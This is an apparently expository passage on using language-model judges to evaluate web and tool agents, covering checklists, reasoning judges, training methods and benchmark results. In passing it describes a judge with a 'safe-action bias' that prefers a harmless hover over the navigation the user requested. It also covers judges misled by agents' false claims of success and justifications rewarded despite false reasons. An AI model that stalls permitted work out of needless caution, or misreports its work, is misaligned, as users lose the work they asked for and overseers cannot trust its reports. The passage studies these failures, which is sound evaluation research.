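Kim and colleagues also trained one version of the smaller judge without checklists and another that used checklists but wrote no feedback. Both did substantially worse than the full version, which suggests that writing feedback improves the judge's verdicts on checklist items. The feedback also helps the agent. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.9% when it could read the feedback and revise low-scoring actions. These agents are now old, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

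### How accurately models check single items

RuVerBench measures the step on which every checklist judge depends. It contains 2,458 items, each with one agent's output and a human verdict on whether the output meets the item. Two groups of people labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the items (κ = 0.808). The researchers then rechecked the disagreements. They tested 18 models and averaged each model's balanced accuracy over four categories of item:

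| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length of the output | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7 | GPT-5.4, 89.4 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| A small model, Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |

The best models are close to human annotators, but the human figures are somewhat inflated because the final labels came from the same annotators, and the researchers revisited only the items on which the two groups disagreed. Small models do well on reports but fall far behind on trajectories, where the evidence is spread over many actions, failures and repairs. Only 145 of the coding items are failures, so small gaps between models on the coding half mean little.

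An overall score can also hide a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on coding items about planning but 72.1 on items about tool use. The second score is more relevant to a developer whose checklist mostly concerns tool use.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better here than in LifeSearch, where it agreed with experts on 84% of the items. The two measures differ, since LifeSearch uses plain accuracy, but Peng and colleagues had also removed ambiguous items, and their annotators agreed with each other more than the LifeSearch experts did (κ of 0.808 against 0.715). A developer who writes items quickly will probably get results closer to the 84%.

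The strongest models make different mistakes. The wrong verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on trajectories. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 was strict and tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were lenient and Claude was strict. A second judge from another developer could therefore catch many of the first judge's errors, if there is a good way to settle their disagreements.

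Peng and colleagues tested strict and flexible prompts with six models on a fifth of the items. The strict prompt allowed a yes only if the output met the item explicitly and completely, while the flexible prompt accepted equivalent wording. On coding items, the strict prompt raised the scores of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, the best of the six, by 9.2. The flexible prompt lowered the scores of five of the six models. On reports, most changes were under three points.

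The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, although Kimi K2.6's large drop does not fit that pattern. A fifth of the coding items would also contain only about 30 failures, so one changed verdict can move a score by a point or more. No single wording seems to suit every model, so a developer should try both on labelled items.

Judging several checklist items in one call saves money because the judge reads the output only once. On reports, no model lost more than two points with four items per call. Losses were larger on coding trajectories. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two items per call and 35.4 with five, while Kimi K2.6 lost 20.0 with two. A loss of 35 points would leave a model near the 50 points of random guessing, so the difficulty of judging several items at once may not be the only cause. The software assigned a random verdict when it could not read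 a judge's answer, and a longer list of answers gives more chances for a formatting error.

**Repeated votes.** On coding items, taking the majority of three verdicts instead of a single verdict added between 0.4 and 3.3 points, and the gains flattened after three to five votes. On reports, the gains were around one point or less. Voting only helps on items that the judge gets right more often than not. A majority of three raises a judge's accuracy on an item from 80% to 90%, but lowers it from 40% to 35%. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items, and its score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

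### How item errors add up

A judge that is good at single items can still be poor at deciding whether a whole attempt succeeded. Suppose a checklist has ten items and the judge gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten verdicts are correct is:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

If an attempt must pass all ten items, a judge that is right on 90% of items, with independent errors, will pass a fully successful attempt only 35% of the time. False passes are rare. An attempt that fails exactly one item passes about 4% of the time, because the judge must miss that failure and get the other nine items right. For all ten verdicts to be correct in 90% of cases, the judge would need to be right on about 99% of items.

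Averaging the items avoids the false fails but makes a single failure hard to see. With the same judge, a perfect attempt gets an average score of 0.90 and an attempt with one failed item gets 0.82. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the two often overlap. A developer who needs to catch a particular failure should make that item must-pass and test how accurately the judge decides it.

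Real errors cluster in certain attempts instead of occurring independently. A judge that misreads one confirmation page may get three items wrong at once, while it may get everything right on an easy trajectory. Completely correct checklists are therefore likely to be more common than calculated.

Random errors in judging checklist items largely cancel over many tasks. LifeSearch's judge is wrong on about one item in six, so it will rarely get all 20 items of a report right. But when people ranked the reports of seven agents on 30 tasks, their overall ranking was close to the checklist ranking (a rank correlation of 0.89). So even when the judge makes errors on individual items, checklist scores can be reliable enough to compare agents over a benchmark, but too unreliable to accept or reject a single piece of work.

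### Where checklists go wrong

Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts of leading models and found two main patterns. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence. One item required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a finding about industry diversification. The row contained other information about the study, and Qwen3.5-27B passed it. Another item asked for similar software tests to be merged into one parameterized test, and GPT-5.4 passed an attempt that merged only some of them.

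A judge can also make the related mistake of answering an easier question than the one in the item. For example, one agent had secret instructions never to reveal passwords or mention that rule. It refused to show a password but told the user about the rule. The judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided disclosing its instructions, and it answered yes because the agent had not revealed the password. Splitting compound items helps with the first kind of error, and asking the judge to quote its evidence makes both kinds easier to spot.

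In the second pattern, the judge adds requirements. One item required a research report to describe a filter on GitHub that blocks copies of public code. The report did so, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary mitigation measure. Conditional items make this error more likely. An item that applies only when the agent meets a login page should also include the right answer for attempts in which the agent never meets one.

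A model can also invent requirements earlier, when it writes the checklist. Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd sometimes listed a step involving a page the site did not have, such as visiting a "customer reviews" section. No action can complete such a step, so the scores become misleading. Checking the list against the real site before using it would remove most of these items.

Missing items are harder to notice, because the judge can answer every question correctly and still accept a bad attempt. If the ticket agent buys two refundable tickets instead of one, all four items in the example still hold. The AgentHorizon attempt that published unrequested changelog text would also pass a list that covered only the user's goals. MyPCBench's judge is instructed to ignore anything outside the item it is checking, so it cannot make up for a gap in the list. A developer can add an item such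 as "the agent made no other purchases and sent no other messages", but checking it takes a lot of work because the judge has to search the whole trajectory for other purchases or messages.

Items can also describe one way to reach the goal instead of the goal itself. In MyPCBench, a Claude agent investigated three projects in a task-tracking application by requesting the data through the browser's console. The checklist required the agent to open the projects, so the judge marked that item as failed. This is fair if the user wanted something to happen on the screen, but an agent that only needs to find information should be free to get it another way.

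Zhang and colleagues, who built WebArbiter, attribute some of Web-Shepherd's failures on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, to the same weakness. Tasks there often have several valid routes. An agent might reach the same issue through the search box or a project's menu, and a checklist that expects the menu would undervalue the search. WebArbiter is a rival system, so Zhang and colleagues have an interest in this explanation, but Kim and colleagues' own results give it some support. With GPT-4o as the agent, using Web-Shepherd to choose actions lowered success on GitLab from 18 of 32 tasks (56.3%) to 15 (46.9%). This evidence is thin, because the difference is only three tasks and the weaker GPT-4o-mini improved on the same set.

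On content-management tasks, where the steps follow a more standard pattern, Web-Shepherd raised GPT-4o's success rate from 31.4% to 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini's from 22.9% to 45.7%. Zhang and colleagues agree that checklists work comparatively well on these tasks. For tasks that give the agent more freedom, a developer can collect several successful attempts that took different routes and run the checklist on each. If an item marks any of these attempts as a failure, either the item describes a particular route or the judge cannot check it reliably.

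## Judging an agent by writing a justification first

A reasoning judge works out what matters in the situation it is given, writes down its reasons, and then gives a verdict, whereas a checklist fixes the questions before the judge sees an attempt. The reasoning judge can therefore accept an approach that nobody foresaw, but it can also pick the wrong criteria or misread the record of the attempt, and then argue convincingly for a bad choice.

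### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token at a time and bases each token on the input and on everything it has written so far. Zhang and colleagues, who built the web judge WebArbiter, write the probability of a judgment as a product over its tokens:

P(judgment | x) = P(j₁ | x) · P(j₂ | x, j₁) · P(j₃ | x, j₁, j₂) · …

Here x is everything the judge reads, and j₁, j₂ and so on are the tokens it writes. If the verdict comes last, it depends on the justification as well as on x. For example, a judge that has just written that the fare page lists the ticket as non-refundable is much more likely to write "fail". If the verdict comes first, it depends only on x, so the explanation that follows cannot change it.

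In an invented example, a judge mentions the fare type in 70% of its justifications. It fails the attempt 95% of the time when it mentions the fare type and 10% of the time when it does not. The overall chance of a correct "fail" is:

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

The verdict depends mostly on whether the judge notices the fare type while writing. A mistake in the justification affects the verdict just as much, so a judge that wrongly writes "the ticket is refundable" will probably pass the attempt.

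When a model writes its reasons first, they can shape its verdict, but it may also lean towards one answer from the start and write reasons that fit. The evidence on whether this order helps is mixed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became less consistent when they were told to give a verdict without an explanation. But in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model that rated short texts from 0 to 2 agreed more with human ratings when it gave the score before the explanation. Because the researchers needed only the scores, this order also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. Rating a short text involves much less checking than judging an agent, which may be why writing the explanation first did not help.

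### Prompted and trained judges, hidden and visible reasoning

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model instructed to explain before it decides. The MyPCBench judge, for example, cites specific steps before writing "success" or "failure". A developer can change a prompted judge by editing the prompt. Developers make a trained judge by adjusting the model itself, using example judgments or rewards for correct verdicts. This takes labelled data and computing time, but it can make a small model good enough for the job. Zhang and colleagues chose training because prompted models often wrote superficial, inconsistent reasons that did not explain why an action advanced the task.

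Many current models also reason before they begin their visible answer, and the provider may hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Developers can often adjust the amount of reasoning with a "reasoning effort" setting, which *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varies in its tests of prompted judges. The order of the justification and verdict in such a model's answer does not show when the model reached its verdict. The model may reason at length even when the prompt asks only for a verdict, and it may settle on a verdict before writing the justification that appears above it.

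The justification can also sound more certain than the reasoning behind it. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a judge compares two answers to an ambiguous arithmetic question. In its reasoning, the judge first decides that the question probably means exponentiation and prefers the first answer. It then calls the case confusing and chooses the second. The short final justification admits the ambiguity but states that the second answer "correctly interpreted it as multiplication". Someone who read only that sentence would not know that the judge had earlier preferred the other answer.

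### The four fields of a WebArbiter judgment

WebArbiter compares two actions that a web agent might take next. It reads the user's instruction, the agent's earlier actions and thoughts, the starting and current web addresses, and the page's accessibility tree, a text version of the page that lists and numbers its links, buttons and other elements. It also reads the two candidate actions, each with the agent's stated reason for it. In training, all of this had to fit into 8,192 tokens, which is enough for many single steps but much too short for most long trajectories.

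The main versions of WebArbiter build on Qwen2.5 models, which do not reason separately before answering, so all the judge's written reasoning is visible. The prompt asks for four labelled fields. Suppose the ticket agent has reached the fare page. Candidate 1 is to select the 74-euro fare, and Candidate 2 is to open the list of refundable fares. An invented judgment might look like this:

| Field | What it contains | In the ticket example |
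|---|---|---|
| State | A summary of the page and the progress so far | The agent has found the requested journey. The page shows a 74-euro fare marked non-refundable and a link to refundable fares. The agent has not paid yet. |
| Criteria | What matters for this choice, with weights | Meeting the user's conditions (50%), progress towards the purchase (30%), ease of reversing the step (20%) |
| Analysis | A comparison of the candidates on those criteria | Candidate 1 moves closer to payment, but with a ticket that breaks the refund condition. Candidate 2 takes an extra click but leads to fares that may meet it. The agent can reverse either step before paying. |
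| Answer | The better candidate | Candidate 2 |

The judge has to describe the page first, so the refund terms are already in the text when it compares the candidates. A reader can also use the fields to tell whether the judge misread the page (the first field has the wrong fare type) or the request (the second is missing a refund condition).

The weights resemble those of a checklist, but no formula uses them. The software reads only the answer, which need not follow from the weights. In two of the four example judgments that Zhang and colleagues print, the weights add up to 90% and 110% instead of 100%.

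The researchers use a knockout tournament to choose among five candidate actions. The judge compares two candidates at a time and the winners advance, so four comparisons produce a final choice. The judge writes new criteria for each comparison, so no single justification explains why the final choice was better than all the others.

### How WebArbiter learns to judge

Zhang and colleagues trained WebArbiter on the same dataset as the checklist judge Web-Shepherd. The dataset contains about 30,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect action for the same step.

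The first stage is imitation. For 10,000 of the pairs, OpenAI's o3 wrote a justification that derived criteria from the task, applied them to the page and ended with the correct action. WebArbiter learned to reproduce these texts by lowering this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of o3's text | the input and o3's text so far)

This teaches the model the format and o3's way of arguing, but it also passes on o3's biases. The loss weights every token equally, so the tokens that name the right action count no more than any others.

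The second stage is reinforcement learning on the remaining 20,000 pairs. WebArbiter writes a complete judgment, and software compares its answer with the label. The reward is +1 if they match and −1 if they do not. Training maximizes:

average reward − β · (drift from the imitated model)

The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the judge's token probabilities have moved since the end of the first stage. With β at 0.001, this term makes the judge less likely to lose the style it has learned.

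The researchers optimize this objective with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. For each pair of actions, WebArbiter writes seven judgments, which differ because the model samples its words at random. Each judgment then gets a value called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

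Suppose five of the seven judgments name the right action. The mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each correct judgment has an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct judgments more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once. If all seven judgments are right, or all seven are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that pair.

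Chen and colleagues explain in their RM-R1 paper that using the group's mean as the baseline removes the need for the second model that the older method, PPO, uses to predict rewards.

### RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Models

Before judging a pair of chatbot replies, RM-R1 classifies the question. For conversation, it writes the weighted rubric described earlier. For mathematics, code and other questions that require reasoning, it solves the problem and compares the replies with its solution. In both cases, it is prompted to quote or summarize the replies in its evaluation, which makes its claims easier to check.

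Its training also starts with imitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first set of justifications, but about a quarter of them were wrong. Chen and colleagues gave o3 each wrong justification along with the correct answer, and o3 wrote a new one that led to that answer.

Guo and colleagues trained their Reward Reasoning Models without such an imitation stage. They started with models that already reason at length and used reinforcement learning to shape how the models use that ability for judging. The prompt gives the models general criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness, but no fixed steps.

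Models that write a justification before judging can spend more reasoning on a hard comparison than on an easy one. A developer can also set a maximum length for the reasoning or take a majority vote over several judgments of the same pair. To rank many candidates, the developer can use a knockout tournament or compare every pair and turn the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. With five candidates, a knockout tournament takes four comparisons and comparing every pair takes ten.

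| Judge | What it writes before the verdict | Imitation | Reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter | State, weighted criteria, analysis | 10,000 justifications by o3 | +1 or −1 for the verdict |
| RM-R1 (versions built on ordinary chat models) | Its own rubric or solution, then an evaluation | About 8,700 justifications by Claude and o3 | +1 or −1 for the verdict |
| Reward Reasoning Models | Free reasoning of variable length | None at this stage | +1 or −1 for the verdict |

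### What the reward leaves unchecked

In all three cases, no part of the reward checks whether the reasons are true. Suppose two of the seven judgments in the ticket example choose Candidate 2. One gives the correct reason that the 74-euro fare is non-refundable, while the other gives the false reason that the refundable fares are cheaper. Both get a reward of +1 and the same advantage, so training reinforces the false sentence along with the true one. The drift penalty does not correct this, because it compares the judge with the imitated model and does not use the fare page.

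In one of RM-R1's published examples, a doubtful reason supports a verdict that counts as correct. The judge compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, gives accuracy the highest weight, and marks down the first answer for listing symptoms that are "not typical", including vision loss. This objection is weak because eye damage is a known complication of the disease, but Chen and colleagues present the judgment as based on accurate content. Because the verdict counts as correct, the reward would be +1 with or without the objection.

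Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show the problem in a formula. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then:

average reward = P(correct verdict | input)

The reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct, so two judges that are right equally often get the same average reward, even if one gives sound reasons and the other invents them. A justification can rest on false evidence, miss an important issue or contradict the verdict without lowering the reward for a correct verdict.

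The reward can still encourage true reasons indirectly, because a judge that reads the fare page carefully should choose correctly more often. This pressure is weak when an easier cue predicts the label almost as well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found signs of this in judges of chatbot replies. They trained one judge on its verdicts alone. For another, they multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how well its reasons matched those of human experts. During training, the two judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, but their reasons diverged:

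| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' reasons that the judge also gave | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Share of the judge's reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Other models did the matching and labelling, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise from 18% to 62% is large. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that did not match its reasons.

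*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent effect. It measured how often a judge reached the correct verdict but missed the main reason in a reference explanation. On one set of chatbot replies, verdict-only training raised this rate from 40% to 47% for a judge with 14 billion parameters, but barely changed it for one with 8 billion (46% before, 45% after). The rate was 59% for the largest Reward Reasoning Model, and 33% and 51% for two versions of RM-R1 of the same size.

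Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. A justification can differ from a reference and still be valid, as Sun and colleagues point out, so these percentages do not mean that all the mismatched reasons were false.

Neither study tested judges of agents. Zhang and colleagues evaluated WebArbiter by its verdicts and by how many tasks agents completed with its help, so we don't know how often its correct choices rest on false statements. Imitating o3 first may have partly protected its reasoning against such errors, but a developer would have to check a sample of justifications against the web pages to find out.

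### Two mistakes by WebArbiter

Zhang and colleagues describe two mistakes WebArbiter made on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. In the first, the user asked to see a to-do list. Both candidate actions used the correct link, but one clicked it and the other only moved the pointer over it. WebArbiter chose the hover, writing that it "preserves flexibility", while a click "may trigger unnecessary navigation". But the user had asked for that navigation, and hovering did nothing on that page, so the agent wasted a step.

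The researchers call this a safe-action bias. Correctness and safety had the highest weight, at 40%, but the printed analysis rates both actions as safe and gives the hover better marks for progress and efficiency. The preference for caution therefore influenced criteria that should have favoured the click, and reducing the weight on safety might not have changed the verdict.

They attribute the mistake to the text version of the page, which does not show what happens when the pointer moves over a link, and suggest adding images or feedback from the site. An ordinary screenshot would not show what hovering does either, so trying the action where it is harmless seems more useful. The same bias could stop the ticket agent from ever paying if the judge kept preferring another look at the fare conditions. Caution makes sense just before an irreversible payment, but the judge has to recognize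 when the agent has checked enough.

In the second case, the user wanted to set a status message. The first candidate's stated reason was to use the "Set status" option, which was element 6678, but its action clicked element 6780. The other candidate opened the profile settings. WebArbiter listed "correct element reference" among its criteria, described element 6780 as a clickable menu option, and chose the first candidate. It seems to have relied on the agent's description instead of looking up the element number.

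WebArbiter sometimes catches this kind of mismatch, as it did in another GitLab task where a candidate claimed to open the relevant request but clicked an unrelated one. Its check of the element is therefore unreliable, even when it lists that check as a criterion. A program can do this check better by looking up each element number and putting the element's actual label next to the proposed action. The judge would then see when the agent's reason and its click did not match.

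### Criteria that suit the conclusion

WebArbiter reads both candidates before it writes its criteria. This helps it focus on the difference that matters, but also lets it choose criteria that favour the candidate it already prefers.

Suppose a judge rates the two candidates in the ticket example from 0 to 1. Selecting the 74-euro fare gets 0 for refund terms, 1 for progress and 1 for price. Opening the list of refundable fares gets 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The weights then decide the winner:

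| Weights for refund terms, progress and price | Select the 74-euro fare | Open the refundable fares |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The second set of weights leads to the wrong action even though every rating is the same. A reader who checks only the facts in the analysis would find no error. The fault is in the criteria, because the user stated the refund as a condition and a low weight makes it a preference.

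Some of RM-R1's training examples may encourage this habit. o3 was told which reply had to win when it rewrote the failed justifications, so it could choose criteria that favored that reply. The resulting reasons may still be good, but the method does not test whether a judge that hadn't been told the answer would have reached it using the same criteria.

A developer can reduce the risk by splitting the judgment into two calls. In the first call, the judge sees the instruction and the current page and writes the criteria. In the second, it sees the candidates and applies the criteria to them. The criteria may still be poor, but the judge can no longer fit them to a candidate. Using two calls costs more, and the judge may overlook an issue that only the candidates reveal.

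### Fluent reasons for a wrong verdict

A wrong judgment can read just as well as a correct one. For the finished attempt that bought the non-refundable ticket, a judge might write:

> The agent found the requested journey and paid 74 euros, which is within the user's limit. It chose a fare the user can cancel and emailed the receipt. All of the user's conditions are met, so the verdict is pass.

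Everything the passage says about the journey, the price and the receipt is true. Its only false claim is about the fare, and the verdict depends on that claim. The true details make the passage more convincing, but they don't make the verdict more likely to be right.

Fluency is also a poor guide because training can improve it separately from accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of WebArbiter on justifications without explicit criteria, its explanations became more fluent and coherent, but it chose the right action less often than the full version.

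A judge can also present a claim from the text it is judging as its own finding. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asked for advertisements with a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3-mini credited one reply for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", while the stronger o3 compared their actual lengths with the limit. Both chose the right reply, but o3-mini's reason would have applied equally to a reply with a false label. An agent that falsely says it has booked a refundable ticket can mislead a judge in the same way.

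A reader can check a justification quickly by finding the claim that would reverse the verdict if false and comparing it with the trajectory. In the passage above, that is the claim about cancellation, and the fare page shows whether it is true. The check is easier if the judge must name the step and quote the page text that supports each decisive claim. Software can then confirm that the quotation exists, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

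## How the three formats compare when tested on agents

Zhang and colleagues compared WebArbiter, their reasoning judge, with the checklist judge Web-Shepherd and several prompted models on WebPRMBench, a benchmark of single steps from web tasks. WebArbiter scored highest by a wide margin. The judges also differ in their training and base models, so it is hard to tell how much of that margin comes from writing a justification.

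### WebPRMBench and its two measures

Each of the 1,150 steps in WebPRMBench has one correct action and four wrong ones. The correct actions come from successful trajectories, which annotators shortened by removing unnecessary steps. Several models proposed the wrong actions, and the researchers used rules and manual review to discard any that might also have worked. Clicks make up 70% of the correct actions and 78% of the wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well by looking only at the type of action.

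Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the correct action to a wrong one. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of steps on which it prefers the correct action to all four wrong ones. If a judge were right on each pair with probability p, and its mistakes were independent, the two would be linked by a simple formula:

best-of-N accuracy = p⁴

The table compares this prediction with the results, which are averages over four groups of websites:

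| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Predicted best-of-N (p⁴) | Actual best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.2% | 63.3% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 82.1% | 45.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 82.6% | 46.6% | 56.9% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 66.4% | 19.4% | 43.3% |

(The paper prints 64.3% as Web-Shepherd's pairwise average, but its four group results average 66.4%.)

Every judge does better than the formula predicts because its mistakes cluster on hard steps. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same pairwise accuracy, but GPT-5's best-of-N accuracy is 8.6 points higher. When GPT-5 fails a step, it gets about 2.1 of the four pairs wrong, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini, so its errors fall on fewer steps. A developer who wants a judge to choose among several actions should therefore measure best-of-N accuracy directly.

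Chance accuracy also depends on the format. A judge that scores each action separately, as Web-Shepherd does, would rank the correct one first 20% of the time if its scores were random. A pairwise judge that flipped a coin for every comparison would pick the correct action in all four 6% of the time.

### Familiar and unfamiliar websites

The average gives each of the four groups equal weight, although one has 707 steps and another has 30. Mind2Web covers ordinary public websites, and WebArena uses copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. AssistantBench has research tasks on the open web, and WorkArena has office tasks in business software. The best-of-N results differ a great deal between them:

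| Judge | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average of the groups | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% | 58.5% |

WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd were both trained on Mind2Web examples. WebArbiter beats GPT-5 by 27 points on Mind2Web, but GPT-5 is ahead on WebArena. On the 443 steps outside Mind2Web, WebArbiter chooses correctly on about 308 and GPT-5 on about 300. So WebArbiter's nine-point lead in the headline average comes mostly from websites like those in its training data. Roughly matching GPT-5 on other sites is still a good result for a 7-billion-parameter model, because it costs much less to run. But developers now have stronger general-purpose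 models than GPT-5, and this comparison doesn't show how well those would do.

Web-Shepherd's training helped it much less on unfamiliar sites. On WorkArena, the 3-billion-parameter version had a pairwise accuracy of 50.0% and a best-of-N accuracy of 21.2%, almost exactly what random scores would give. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model from the same family as its base but without Web-Shepherd's training, had a pairwise accuracy of 64.5%.

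Kim and colleagues, who built Web-Shepherd, reported much higher WebArena scores on their own benchmark than the judge got on WebPRMBench. On their 69 WebArena steps, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked the correct action first 95.7% of the time with a reference checklist and 94.2% with its own. On the 201 WebArena steps in WebPRMBench, it did so 43.9% of the time. The Mind2Web results are much closer, at about 77% on Kim and colleagues' benchmark with the judge's own checklists and 73.7% on WebPRMBench.

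The wrong actions in WebPRMBench may be more plausible, since some come from stronger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new WebArena steps may also be harder, or Zhang and colleagues may have run the rival judge in a way that hurt its performance. Each team reports that its judge is far ahead on its own benchmark, so a developer choosing between them should test both on the same steps from the websites the agent will use.

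### How much of the gap comes from the format

Zhang and colleagues also trained other versions of their judge from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The answer-only versions learned to name the better of two actions without writing any reasons. The table gives best-of-N accuracy, with the three groups outside Mind2Web averaged:

| Training | Mind2Web | Other three groups | All four groups |
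|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 44.0% | 42.8% |
| Answers only, 10,000 examples | 60.8% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| Justifications by o3, 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Answers only, all 30,000 examples | 60.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Justifications by o3, then answers only | 61.2% | 57.6% | 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without imitation | 86.0% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| The same, with explicit criteria | 88.0% | 49.0% | 58.8% |
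| Justifications without explicit criteria, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 42.1% | 55.2% |
| WebArbiter (justifications with criteria, then reinforcement learning) | 89.5% | 69.6% | 74.6% |

WebArbiter's average is 31.3 points above Web-Shepherd's. A version of WebArbiter trained on the same data, but only on the answers, is 12.5 points above Web-Shepherd, so written reasons can't account for the whole gap. That 12.5-point lead depends on how the scores are averaged, however. Web-Shepherd is 12.8 points better than the answer-only judge on Mind2Web and much worse elsewhere. Averaged over all 1,150 steps, the two are almost level, at 58.5% and 57.9%.

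The fairest test of justifications trains both versions of the judge on 10,000 examples. The judge trained on o3's justifications scored 60.3%, and the one trained on answers alone scored 54.0%. Most of this six-point gain comes from WorkArena, where the difference was 16 points; in the other groups it was between 2.6 and 3.5. The answer-only judge scored 39.6% on WorkArena with 10,000 examples and 52.9% with 30,000, so more data closed much of the gap.

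The gain may also come partly from o3 itself, because its justifications add a stronger model's knowledge of web pages to the bare answers. A test with justifications from a weaker model would show whether writing them is enough to produce the gain.

The answer-only judge also looks like a weak baseline. Tripling its training data raised its accuracy on Mind2Web by only 0.1 points, although all the new examples came from Mind2Web. Reinforcement learning reached at least 86% on the same benchmark. This suggests that the researchers' answer-only training used the data poorly, and a better training method might have narrowed the gap without adding reasoning.

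Reinforcement learning, the last step in building WebArbiter, raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 74.6%. This step also used 20,000 examples that the judge had not seen in the first stage. Every version trained with reinforcement learning writes reasons, so the experiments don't show how much an answer-only judge would gain from the same training. The reward depends only on the verdict, so it could also be used to train an answer-only judge. The experiments also don't separate the contributions of reasoning, reinforcement learning and additional data to the 14-point gain.

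The content of the judge's justifications makes a large difference. The version that learned from justifications without explicit criteria had the best result on Mind2Web, 94.3%, but only 42.1% on the other sites. The answer-only judge reached 54.1% on those sites, so a judge that writes reasons can transfer worse than one that writes none. Zhang and colleagues think that without criteria the judge tends to rationalize whatever looks plausible. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not check the reasons the judge wrote.

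Web-Shepherd-8B also has a different base model, Qwen3-8B. A version of WebArbiter built on the same model reached 76.7%, so this difference does not explain WebArbiter's lead. It does make Web-Shepherd harder to compare with the answer-only judge, which Zhang and colleagues built only on the older Qwen2.5.

Their results table contains no scalar reward model for web agents, although the paper criticizes such models. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained a scalar version of their 3-billion-parameter judge, Web-Shepherd, on the same data with the Bradley–Terry loss. The scalar version did worse, especially on WebArena, and made poor use of the checklist. But Web-Shepherd writes feedback before it marks the checklist items, so this test does not separate the benefit of the checklist from the benefit of writing.

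### A similar test with tool calls

In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained three judges of agents that call software tools, all from the same base model, Qwen3-4B. Each of the benchmark's 984 samples pairs a correct call or reply with a plausible wrong one. One judge learned only the answers, another learned to write reasoning like GPT-5-mini's before answering, and the third also wrote its reasoning but was trained with reinforcement learning.

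On data unlike the training examples, accuracy fell by 20.4% for the answer-only judge and 13.6% for the judge that copied written reasoning. The judge trained with reinforcement learning improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data and had the best average among models not run through a commercial API. This supports the WebPRMBench finding that learning from written reasons helps on unfamiliar tasks. But Li and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning without reasoning, so for tool calls, too, it is unclear whether the gain came from the reasoning or the reinforcement learning.

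Many of the open models and judges built for other kinds of work, such as mathematics or web navigation, struggled to exceed 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Web-Shepherd was in this group. Commercial models did much better, but their lead may be slightly inflated because two of those tested, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had also helped decide which samples to keep.

### Choosing actions on live websites

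A judge's accuracy on recorded steps matters only if it helps an agent finish more tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on WebArena-Lite, the set of 165 live web tasks that Kim and colleagues had used, again with five candidate actions at each step. The table shows the share of tasks completed by agents running on two OpenAI models:

| Website | GPT-4o-mini, no judge | With Web-Shepherd | With WebArbiter | GPT-4o, no judge | With Web-Shepherd | With WebArbiter |
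|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
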